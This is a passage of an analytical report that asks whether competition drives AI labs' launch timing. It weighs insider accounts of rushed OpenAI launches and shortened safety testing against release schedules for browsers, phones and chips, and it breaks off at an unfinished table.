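More than three years later, Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) identified the rival as Anthropic, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to the full story, which Inside Retail reprinted, OpenAI heard rumours in mid-November that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One of the four recalled the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

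OpenAI could launch a chatbot in two weeks because it already had suitable projects. Some employees were building a "super-assistant", and the co-founder John Schulman was working on a chat interface. Officials had considered launching the assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. If that was still the plan in November, the rumour brought the launch forward by about three and a half months. But Reuters reports only that they considered the date, so OpenAI might have launched earlier even without the rumour.

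The release dates alone would be misleading in this case. Anthropic launched Claude 104 days after ChatGPT, so Anthropic looks like the follower, and a test that compares launches a few days apart would not pair the two. OpenAI may have hurried to beat a launch that Anthropic was not planning. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and later said that it held the model back to do safety research.

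Reuters' sources spoke three and a half years after the events, when both companies were preparing to sell shares and had become bitter rivals. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives, and Schulman did not respond. The New York Times account is less likely to suffer from faulty memory because it appeared within three months of the launch, but the two stories may share sources.

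Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, later testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Her testimony fits a hurried launch but doesn't show that a rival was the reason. OpenAI might also have neglected to tell the board because it thought the product was minor, which would fit the company's apparent surprise at ChatGPT's success.

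### One week of tests for GPT-4o

Three people anonymously told The Washington Post, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted in July 2024, that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o and that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol to meet it. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week.

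A representative of the team responsible for these tests confirmed that they took a week. He called that sufficient but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners, said the launch had been stressful for staff, and promised more time in future. The compressed schedule is therefore well established, but whether it made the tests worse is still in dispute.

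The representative also said that he and company leaders had agreed on a fallback plan in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result would therefore have changed the model but not necessarily the launch date, so an on-schedule launch does not show whether the tests went well. The team had also rehearsed for a few weeks beforehand and booked evaluators in several cities, so the single week does not include all the work.

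The article does not explain why the leaders chose that date. GPT-4o came out the day before Google's I/O conference, so competition with Google is a plausible reason, but none of the people in the article mention it. A company with no rivals could also set a date and then find it had left too little time for testing.

Two former employees spoke under their own names. William Saunders, who resigned in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. He had left before the GPT-4o tests, so he was describing earlier products. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on long-term safety, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both remarks support the claim that launch dates put pressure on safety work at OpenAI, but neither attributes those dates to a rival.

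### Days of testing in 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models, citing eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the model in question was o3 and that, according to the sources, OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester calling the approach "reckless".

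These reports compare the few days of testing for o3 with six months for GPT-4. But those six months also covered safety research and changes to the model, so the comparison may overstate how much testing shrank.

A tester who had five days to test a model knows that directly, but probably heard the reason from a manager or inferred it from the news. The reason is harder to guess for o3, because OpenAI announced the model 117 days before releasing it. A wish to beat a rival to the announcement can't explain why testers were still short of time in April. OpenAI may have kept changing the model and given testers a late version, or it may have hurried the release after rivals launched in the meantime.

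### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

The evidence that a launch date was moved is strongest for GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to people familiar with the memo cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The Information, which first reported the memo, said Altman also used it to tell staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents.

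A few days later, *The Verge* published *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. Its unnamed sources said OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but had moved the launch up to the 9th because of pressure from competitors. OpenAI did not reply before publication. The model came out on the 11th.

OpenAI denied that the code red determined when GPT-5.2 came out. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer and business products, told reporters that the code red helped with the release but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said the company had worked on the model for many months. Other executives said selected customers had been testing it for several weeks, which Kahn notes would mean that OpenAI had finished it before the memo. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT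 after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that OpenAI's executives said it was incorrect to view GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3.

Most of this is compatible with the leak. OpenAI could have finished GPT-5.2 in November, planned to release it in late December and then moved the release up. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert* makes a similar point, that the timing of a release is a strategic decision however long the company has worked on the model. Only Simo's remark about the week directly contradicts the unnamed sources. Those sources predicted the launch date to within two days, so they evidently knew something about the schedule. That makes their account of the earlier plan more credible but doesn't confirm it.

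If the original date was before Christmas, OpenAI moved the launch by less than two weeks. It could have done this just by holding a finished model for less time. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees wanted a delay to improve the model further. This suggests that launching earlier somewhat reduced the model's quality, but it is not evidence that OpenAI cut safety tests. Simo said the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

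The memo is better evidence of racing than the launch date. It shows OpenAI moving people and computing power from other projects to ChatGPT because of rivals, and Simo confirmed on the record that ChatGPT had received more resources. Fortune (2025) reported that two days before the launch, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap said at a conference that the code red was largely about improving particular areas of the models faster. OpenAI also delayed other products under the same memo, so stronger rivalry could reduce the number of launches a firm makes in a given month.

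Altman said afterwards that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT less than he feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. OpenAI was responding to what it thought a rival might do to it, as it had with the rumour about Anthropic in 2022. A study that measured the actual damage from each rival launch would not have predicted such a strong response.

### Musk v. Altman

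Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. The case made many internal emails public, but little of what emerged bears on launch dates. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes exhibits the court released from 29 April to 1 May, which mostly concern OpenAI's founding, funding and control. This is unsurprising, because neither side had to prove why a model came out on a particular day.

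The emails show that rivalry with Google worried OpenAI's founders long before the company sold a chatbot. In January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". That December, he put its chance of being relevant at 0 percent without a dramatic change in execution and resources, and said it needed billions of dollars a year. Because the emails were written at the time, they aren't shaped by hindsight. But they concern money and organisation, and Musk had left the board before he wrote the second, so they can't show whether OpenAI later hurried a launch.

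Some of the testimony concerned safety procedures. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that GPT-4 was deployed in India before an internal safety board had reviewed it, which was one of the reasons OpenAI's directors briefly fired Altman in 2023. The episode would be evidence of racing only if someone had shown that a competitor was the reason for the early deployment.

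Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun" document had appeared after two weeks of testimony, and quoted the judge as saying that the case came down to whom the jurors believed. Each side therefore had reason to make the other look bad. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from his former colleagues. OpenAI's lawyers got a former employee to agree that the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's firm, xAI. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI. The verdict did not settle any question about launch timing.

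Lawsuits over harm to users may eventually produce better evidence. Kahn mentions several against OpenAI, including one that began the day GPT-5.2 came out. A plaintiff who claims a model was unsafe has good reason to ask how long the company tested it, who set the launch date and why.

### How much weight each kind of source deserves

| Kind of source | Example | Main advantage | Likely distortion |
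|---|---|---|---|
| Document from the time | Altman's "code red" memo | Later events can't change it | The writer may exaggerate a threat to motivate staff |
| Sworn testimony | Zilis on the board's concern | Lying is a crime, and the other side can ask questions | Lawyers choose the topics, and witnesses protect themselves |
| Named recollection | Saunders on rushed safety work | Readers can check what the person was in a position to know | Someone who resigned in protest may want to justify leaving |
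| Anonymous reporting | The four people who spoke to Reuters | People can reveal things that their employer would punish | Readers can't judge the source's access or grudges |
| Company statement | Simo on GPT-5.2 | The speaker probably knows the real reason | The company wants to look careful and unworried |

The table lists sources roughly from strongest to weakest, but what a source was in a position to know can matter more than its type. An anonymous person who was in the room when Altman set a date is a better witness to his reasons than a director who testifies under oath but was never told about the launch. Additional anonymous sources also add less support than they seem to, since four people may all have heard the story from the same colleague. The claim that Anthropic launched 15 minutes early on 5 February 2026 ranks below everything in the table because the articles that make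 it do not cite even an anonymous source.

A general denial is weak evidence because a company would probably issue one whether or not a rival had influenced its launch date. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a firm moved a launch because of a rival. If firms deny this 90 percent of the time when it is true and always when it is false, a denial lowers the probability only from 50 percent to about 47 percent (0.9 / 1.9). OpenAI's claim that customers had tested GPT-5.2 for several weeks deserves more weight because the company named some of them, including Notion, Shopify and Zoom, and they could have contradicted the claim.

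Executives may also present the same decision differently to staff and to the public. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had filed confidentially for a share offering, and OpenAI followed a week later. Altman told CNBC that he did not want to rush OpenAI's offering. But three people told Reuters that he had recently clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether the company could be ready so soon, and had told her to find a way or hire bankers who could. Another person said Friar had since said that the leadership agreed on timing. Reuters also reported that executives at both firms had pressed their advisers for information about the other firm's plans. Although this concerns share offerings rather than models, it is unusually direct evidence that the two firms try to learn each other's dates.

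Outside experts have less access than insiders, and they have their own interests. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa". Arena benefits when people see a close contest. His prediction would also usually come true if the firms ignored each other, because both were launching about once a month by then.

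In October 2026, OpenAI decided to halt GPT-6.1 Astra and rework it for a month, giving up a flagship launch while its rivals were releasing theirs. Because the decision involved a sacrifice, it is better evidence than anything Simo said that the company's launches depend on readiness. But it shows only that OpenAI will wait when the problem is serious enough.

### Why the record is mostly about OpenAI

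Insider accounts can supply the date a firm would have chosen without its rival, which lists of releases don't include. But they can't show how often firms move their launches, because journalists are more likely to write about a launch that was moved than one that went ahead as planned. Suppose firms make 200 launches and move ten of them because of rivals. If journalists write about the reasons for half of the moved launches and 2 percent of the others, they will produce about nine stories, five of them about moved launches. Someone who read only these stories would think that firms had moved more than half of their launches because of rivals, when they had moved 5 percent.

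The sample is also skewed towards OpenAI, which has had a public leadership crisis, prominent resignations and a trial at which its executives testified, all of which encourage people to talk or force them to. If Google's staff talk less, Google will appear to race less. A few reports do cover other firms. In early 2023, Google told an AI team to prioritise a response to ChatGPT over its other work, according to a memo that CNBC reported and Fortune (2023) described. Google would not confirm that it was planning a public chatbot and said it was still testing its technology internally. Three people told Reuters that around late 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Both accounts describe changes in research priorities, which affect the speed of development more than moving a launch by a week does.

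These accounts often appear long after the events. The Washington Post published its story about GPT-4o two months after the launch, and Reuters published its account of ChatGPT three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. It is therefore too early to conclude much from the lack of similar accounts of the launches of late 2026.

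## Release schedules in browsers, smartphones and chips

Insider accounts rarely reveal when a firm would have released a product if it had no rivals. Makers of browsers, smartphones and chips often follow published or annual schedules, so their release dates show what regular launches look like in competitive industries.

### Browsers

In July 2010, Chromium Blog's *Release Early, Release Often* (2010) announced that Google would release a new version of its Chrome browser every six weeks instead of about every three months. Google wanted to get finished features to users sooner, make the schedule more predictable and take pressure off its engineers. Under the old schedule, an unfinished feature meant overtime, a delay to the whole release or a three-month wait for the next one. With releases every six weeks, engineers could leave the feature for the next release. Shorter intervals between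 releases can therefore mean that engineers are less rushed.

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, followed in 2011. Firefox 4 had come out 425 days after the previous main version. From Firefox 6 to Firefox 13, every interval was exactly 42 days. Mozilla said it wanted to get improvements to users, and new standards to web developers, faster. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, by Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, reports that Mozilla also made the change partly to compete with Chrome, which was taking its users. Rivalry therefore helped determine the length of the interval, but each release date then followed from the fixed schedule, so a test for reactions to individual Chrome releases would miss this influence.

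The later changes were as follows.

| Browser | New interval | Announced | Started | Main reasons the maker gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 4 weeks | September 2019 | Early 2020 | Getting features out sooner, flexibility when the market changes |
| Chrome | 4 weeks | March 2021 | Third quarter of 2021 | Better testing and release processes made it possible |
| Edge | 2 weeks | 11 June 2026 | 27 August 2026 | Faster features and security improvements, smaller changes |
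| Firefox | 2 weeks | Early July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Faster fixes, fewer unscheduled updates |
| Chrome | 2 weeks | 3 March 2026 | 8 September 2026 | Faster features and fixes, easier debugging |

Mozilla announced Firefox's move to a four-week release cycle in *Moving Firefox to a faster 4-week release cycle* (2019), and Chrome followed with the change described in Mineer's *Speeding up Chrome's release cycle* (2021). In 2026, Chrome, Edge and Firefox all switched to two-week cycles within 12 days of each other. Google announced its plan first, in Mason and Ravichandran's *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (2026), although the start dates alone would suggest that it was responding to Microsoft and Mozilla. Microsoft also had a technical reason to adopt a similar schedule, because it builds Edge on Chrome's open-source code.

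There may also have been a shared cause. Mason and Ravichandran (2026) write in *Fresher features, faster fixes* that automated AI tools and reports from the public are producing more security patches. Once a patch is in Chrome's public code, attackers can study it before users receive it, so a shorter interval reduces the risk. Mozilla had already been releasing updates between its main versions, as many as six for Firefox 152 (*Firefox new release cadence and what to expect*, Mozilla, 2026). In May, Meehan's *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (2026) announced Mozilla's plan to schedule these smaller updates weekly.

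The more frequent releases did not require faster development. Microsoft told customers in *Faster updates, enterprise-friendly schedule* (2026) to expect releases twice as often, each with about half as much new content. According to Borisov's *Firefox to Test a Two-Week Release Cycle Starting in September*, Mozilla wrote that Firefox would not get twice as many features and presented the new schedule as an experiment.

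Chrome's first two releases on its new two-week schedule were due on 8 and 22 September, and Firefox's two-week releases started on 1 September. If both keep to this schedule, every Firefox release will be exactly seven days from a Chrome release, and a researcher who counts rival launches within a week of each release will always find one.

### Defects and testing after Firefox sped up

Khomh and colleagues compared Firefox versions from the year before and the year after the change, using crash reports and the bugs linked to them. After adjusting for the time between releases, they found no significant difference in the number of bugs reported after release. Mozilla fixed bugs faster after the change, in a median of 6 days instead of 16. But it fixed a smaller share of the bugs found during testing, and the browser crashed sooner after users opened it.

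In a follow-up study, *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*, Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2015) reported that the rapid releases typically ran for 6 minutes before crashing, compared with 11 minutes for the earlier ones. When they asked Mozilla staff about the results, one engineer pointed out that Mozilla had started several other large projects around the same time, including work on memory use, so the new schedule may not have caused the shorter running times.

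The six-week interval was also much shorter than the time Mozilla spent on each version. A version passed through three stages of development and testing, each lasting six weeks, before its public release. Mozilla worked on several versions at once, so it could release every six weeks and still spend at least 18 weeks on each. In general,

versions in preparation = preparation time / release interval.

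An AI firm that spent six weeks testing each model and released one every two weeks would have three models in testing at a time.

In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues examined 312,502 test runs, most of them manual. The median number of runs per day rose from 51 to 127 after the change to rapid releases, but the runs covered fewer features. Testers used almost 1,100 different test cases on Firefox 4, 270 on Firefox 5 and only about 100 on Firefox 12. A Mozilla engineer told the researchers that this let testers concentrate on the areas most likely to fail.

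Many volunteers also stopped taking part. The records contain 6,010 testers for the traditional releases, which cover about five years, and 105 for the rapid ones, which cover about one. The difference in duration exaggerates the fall, but the median number of testers per day also fell, from 1.67 to 1. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contractors to compensate. The engineer said that with a smaller community, Mozilla often heard about problems only after release. A researcher studying AI models would also want to know what firms tested as well as how many tests they ran.

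Frequent releases may not deliver finished work sooner. da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle on Integration Delay*, found that Firefox tended to prioritise the backlog of fixes in its traditional releases, but favoured fixes made during the current cycle in its rapid releases. An older fix could therefore keep waiting while newer ones were released.

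### Smartphones

Apple announced its main new iPhone between 7 and 14 September every year from 2012 to 2025, except in 2020. The phones go on sale before the Christmas shopping season, when Apple usually has its highest sales. In July 2020, during the pandemic, Apple told investors that the new phones would arrive a few weeks later than usual, and it announced them on 13 October. The 2021 announcement was back in September, so the interval between announcements was 399 days before the 2020 one and 336 days after it.

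Trade shows also bring phone launches together. Samsung presented several of its Galaxy S phones at or just before Mobile World Congress, held in Barcelona in late February or early March. It launched its first four Galaxy Note phones around IFA, an electronics show in Berlin in early September, so the Note 4 launched six days before the iPhone 6 in 2014. Samsung then moved its Note launches to August, which left 27 days between the Note 5 and Apple's next phone, and 36 days between the Note 7 and the one after that. If Samsung moved because of Apple, its response made the launches less clustered.

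In September 2016, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Samsung had brought the Note 7 forward because it expected a dull iPhone, and had pushed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines. Some of the phones caught fire, and Samsung recalled them and ended production in October. Samsung's investigation blamed defects in batteries from two suppliers. The case resembles what people fear from a rushed AI launch, but it isn't clear that the earlier date caused the defects.

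Huawei instead chose a launch date close to Apple's. In 2024, a week after Apple sent out invitations for its 9 September event, Huawei announced that it would launch a phone with two folds on 10 September. Huawei at least knew Apple's date when it announced its own. For AI launches, it is rarely clear whether a firm knew its rival's date.

Xiaomi's case is less clear. It launched the Xiaomi 17 on 25 September 2025, about a month earlier in the year than its predecessor, and presented it as a direct competitor to the iPhone 17. But the phone used a new Qualcomm chip, which had also come out about a month earlier in the year than the previous chip. Xiaomi's last three main phones came out two, eight and one days after Qualcomm's chips, so the supplier's schedule, rather than competition with Apple, could explain the earlier launch.

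### Chips

From about 2007, Intel alternated yearly between two kinds of new processor. A "tick" moved an existing design to a manufacturing process with smaller components, and a "tock" introduced a new design on the same process. A new process was therefore due every two years. Changing only the process or the design made each step less risky.

The schedule broke down because the processes became harder to develop. In July 2015, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the latest transitions had taken closer to two and a half years than two. Intel then added a third step, in which it improved an existing design without changing the process. Its next process reached high-volume production only in 2019, about five years after the previous one. During that gap, in 2017, its competitor AMD released much stronger processors than before. Intel's intervals lengthened as competition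 increased, so long intervals are not good evidence that a firm is under little competitive pressure.

Nvidia sped up its release schedule for data-centre chips. It announced the A100 in May 2020, the H100 in March 2022 and the Blackwell generation in March 2024, about two years apart. In May 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company had moved to a one-year rhythm. Nvidia announced Blackwell Ultra in March 2025 and scheduled Rubin for 2026 and Rubin Ultra for 2027. Huang said he showed customers future products so early because they had to plan land and power for data centres two or three years ahead.

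AMD announced its own annual schedule for competing chips in June 2024, the day after a speech by Huang at the same trade show. Both firms therefore compete strongly while following schedules they published in advance. Firms can also announce products regularly even when shipments are delayed. Nvidia had to correct a manufacturing problem with Blackwell, and large shipments began only in late 2024.

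### How regular AI launches are

A simple measure of regularity is the standard deviation of the intervals between releases divided by their average. It is 0 for perfectly even spacing and about 1 for a long series of releases at random times. The AI figures below use the 2026 dates given earlier.

| Series | Average interval in days | Irregularity |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 6 to Firefox 13 | 42 | 0.00 |
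| Main iPhone announcements, 2012 to 2025 | 365 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 | 57 | 0.18 |
| OpenAI flagships, GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra | 57 | 0.32 |
| All Anthropic public releases, February to November | 25 | 0.61 |

The two flagship series are less regular than browser or phone releases but more regular than chance would usually produce. If the launches between the first and last in each series had fallen at random, spacing this even would occur about 1 percent of the time for Opus and 2 percent for OpenAI. This is only weak evidence for a schedule rather than reactions to rivals, because each model takes some minimum time to prepare, which rules out very short intervals even without a schedule. The series also contain only four and five intervals, and a regular product line is easier to find after seeing the dates.

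### Which baseline to use

GPT-5.5 came out 49 days after GPT-5.4. That is a very short gap between new phones but a long one between browser updates, so whether the launch looks hurried depends largely on which product it is compared with.

For point releases of AI models, browsers are a better baseline than smartphones or chips, because browser updates and point releases both improve an existing product and can be delivered over the internet. A researcher can predict a launch date from the recent intervals between releases in the same product line, then check whether the firm launched early. The last three intervals between Opus releases before Opus 5.5 averaged 56 days, which predicts a launch on 18 September. Anthropic launched it four days after that date.

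AI firms have more reason than browser makers to depart from their release schedules. Browser updates are small, free and mostly install themselves, so a maker gains little by taking attention from a rival's update. An AI point release, by contrast, can win paying customers and headlines. A short interval alone does not show that a firm departed from its schedule. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each came about four weeks after the previous version, but only GPT-5.2's launch was reportedly moved because of Google.

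Phones and chips are a better guide for new generations, because they also combine several years of technical work into a product that the maker presents as a major step. Dating each AI generation by the announcement of its first model gives these intervals.

| Firm | Generations | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-5, GPT-6 | 877, 392 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3, Claude 4, Claude 5 | 444, 383 |
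| Google | Gemini 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 371, 342, 316 |

The latest intervals are all within two months of a year, which is normal for generations of phones and Nvidia's chips. Phone and chip makers compete hard on yearly schedules, so the AI firms could still be racing. OpenAI's change from 877 days to 392 is more informative than the yearly interval, although a single change could instead reflect technical progress or a decision about which model to call GPT-5.

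Phone and chip releases are harder to reschedule than AI model releases. A phone maker has to book factories and parts months ahead and has a strong reason to get its phones into shops before Christmas. Chip designers work for years on each generation, so they must set most of the schedule before they know what rivals will offer. Once a model is trained, an AI firm doesn't have to wait for a factory and can move the launch by a week or an hour. A yearly baseline can therefore help judge whether a generation arrived unusually soon, but not whether the firm chose its launch day because of a rival.

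## Race pressure or changed deployment practice

Browser makers doubled their release frequency in 2026 by putting about half as much into each release. AI firms may have done something similar, in which case shorter intervals between models would reflect a change in how firms divide their work into releases. The shorter intervals could also reflect pressure from rivals, or AI tools that speed up the firms' own research.

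### Smaller and more frequent releases

Some firms release several models built on the same base model, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. OpenAI's practice is less clear. According to SoftwareSeni, a software company's blog, GPT-5.5 was the first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, and the models in between were incremental updates. But the losses OpenAI published in November 2026 began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3, so at least one new base model probably came before GPT-5.5.

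Firms also sell one advance in several sizes. In July, OpenAI launched the powerful Sol, the fast Luna and the intermediate Terra together (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). In September, it released a similar family, GPT-6, in two launches on separate dates. Sullivan (2026), in a Fast Company article that Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic, regards many recent releases as repackaged flagships. He notes that the time between wholly new flagships hardly changed during 2026 at either OpenAI or Anthropic.

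Point releases let a firm publish an improvement without waiting for the next generation. GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) attributed the speed both to fierce competition for business customers and to a shift towards continuous, incremental updates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that with so many releases "it's probably getting hard to distinguish one from another".

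Staged rollout can add launches too. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it sold Opus 4.7 to the public, which O'Reilly (2026) describes as an intermediate step between Opus 4.6 and Mythos. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives a reason for such restrictions that is unrelated to rival laboratories. In its model, defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers, and giving both sides a better AI system only intensifies the attacks. Early access for defenders keeps attackers one generation behind. If the steps between generations become smaller, though, a one-generation lead presumably helps defenders less.

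In February 2023, OpenAI argued for frequent deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, because society adapts better to a gradual series of systems than to a sudden jump and developers learn from how people use each one. It published this before the intervals between its releases shortened, so it did not invent the argument to justify its later pace. But OpenAI still averaged more than three months between flagships in 2024, so the argument alone doesn't explain why releases became more frequent afterwards.

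Small steps also have a safety drawback. If a firm repeats its full set of tests only after a large gain over the previous release, a series of small improvements may never trigger them.

### The size of each step

If a firm keeps pace with the frontier, its average gain per release is

yearly gain × days between releases / 365.

The intervals below are Segreto's averages for Anthropic in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

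| Days between releases | Releases a year | Gain per release at 15 ECI points a year | Gain per release at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 55 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 29 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The last column uses Epoch AI's newer estimate that the frontier has advanced by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. A firm can therefore quadruple its launches without making any more progress over the year.

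Anthropic's scores roughly follow this pattern. Between Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, its score rose by 15.3 points over three main releases, or 5.1 points per release. From Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 5 in July 2026, it rose by 11.6 points over four Opus releases, or 2.9 per release. The average interval between releases halved from 120 days to 60, while the yearly gain rose only from 15.5 points to 17.5. The later yearly gain would be about 19 points if measured to Fable 5, which scored slightly higher. The scores are too uncertain to show that the yearly gain really increased by either measure, and the earlier period includes Anthropic's one-off gain from adding reasoning.

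A single monthly step is also hard to detect. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals typically extend 2 to 3 points either side of a score. If the errors are independent and the intervals are ±2.5 points, a model that scores 1.2 points higher than its predecessor has about a 71 percent chance of being better. With a 4.8-point lead, the chance is 99 percent. Adding up a year's gains is therefore more informative than asking whether each release was an improvement.

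More frequent releases can make progress look faster when it isn't, as Epoch AI warns in its study of acceleration. Suppose a laboratory improves steadily by 15 points a year, but outsiders see its progress only on launch days. Its public model is on average 58 days behind its best one if it launches every 116 days, and 14.5 days behind if it launches every 29 days. Switching to the shorter interval therefore raises the average public score once, by about 1.8 points, without any extra research. Epoch AI checked for this effect by drawing a smooth line between releases and still found an acceleration.

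### Pressure from customers and rivals

A firm that releases slowly may lose customers. Tunguz's *The AI Colander* (2026) estimates that models retain just under 10 percent to about 40 percent of their customers after five months, compared with roughly 90 percent for business software. *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that several business leaders told Axios their IT teams avoid long-term commitments to a model so they can change suppliers. According to TechRadar, most traffic in Vercel's data goes to models less than two months old. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume customers use more than 30 models on average.

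The retention and traffic figures don't separate customers who leave a firm from those who move to its newer model. Someone who replaces GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 has left the first model but still pays OpenAI. Frequent releases could therefore cause rapid turnover as well as result from it.

Many customers also don't want the newest flagship. Tunguz found that, among the most popular models on OpenRouter, those below the state of the art processed 84 percent of the text. These models are often far cheaper. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong* quotes Altman saying on a podcast that people keep "buying from the same company", though he was speaking about the whole economy. It also reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18 percent in the second quarter of 2026 while Anthropic's doubled. New spending can evidently shift quickly towards one firm, even if the other's existing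 customers stay.

The leading firms are close enough that a delay can lose them first place. Stanford HAI (2026) found that only 22 points separated first-placed Anthropic from fourth-placed OpenAI on the LMArena ranking in March 2026. Tunguz puts the average time in first place at 41 days.

Firms also expect their rivals to continue. Anthropic said it would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in different countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). Gan models the same fear of losing commercial leadership by slowing down alone, and finds that removing the commercial contest closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination. Both sources concern the speed of research, however, which a firm can change without changing how often it releases models.

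Altman explained the crowded first week of September 2026 by telling CNBC that all the firms were speeding up, partly because everyone had returned from their summer holidays, according to a report relayed by IT之家 (2026). Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at Notre Dame, put more weight on rivalry, saying that the developers were competing for shares of customers' budgets and trying to show that they innovated at least as fast as one another.

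### AI tools inside the laboratories

Mollick (2026) proposed a third explanation on 19 June. He argued that if AI can improve itself even slightly, the firms where this is happening should release products and models more often. He saw such an increase at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other lab.

According to SwiftAlerts, Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code to write training and testing software for the next Claude, and OpenAI's engineers use Codex in the same way. Staff use a released model to help build its successor, but the model doesn't change itself. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself", as quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

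The laboratories have published some measurements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff moved from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. Anthropic's engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, Fortune reports. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 12 percent in May, 22 percent in July and 26 percent in August, according to 新智元. At OpenAI, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday by mid-August. That figure measures how long the agents ran, so time spent on failed work would also increase it.

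These changes came too late to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's average interval had already halved between 2024 and 2025, before Claude led even 1 percent of the work. Earlier tools may have helped, but they were much weaker. While Claude's share of the work rose to 26 percent, the intervals between Opus releases were 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, with no clear downward trend. By Sullivan's count, OpenAI's average interval between flagships rose from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 51 days in the second half (through late September), even as its use of agents grew rapidly.

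Doing 26 percent of the work also limits how much time Claude can save. Suppose a model takes 55 days to prepare, the tasks follow one after another, and Claude's 26 percent takes no time. The remaining work would still take 41 days. To finish in 29, people would have to do everything else 40 percent faster. They might, since Sullivan reports that Claude contributes to more than 90 percent of the work, but training runs and safety tests don't necessarily get shorter when engineers write code faster.

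SwiftAlerts, which found the pattern Mollick described, also warns that more funding, better management or simply deciding to release more often would produce it. Google's burst of releases in the second quarter of 2026 also weakens Mollick's claim that only two firms had sped up. Arnal Dayaratna, an analyst at IDC, told Fast Company he doubted the laboratories were yet seeing the effects of real self-improvement. He attributed the faster releases to competition from open models and a better understanding of what customers want. Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner said firms time releases to protect market share, win business customers and shape investors' expectations.

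### Predictions that would tell the explanations apart

| Observation | Changed practice predicts | Race pressure predicts | AI tools predict | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
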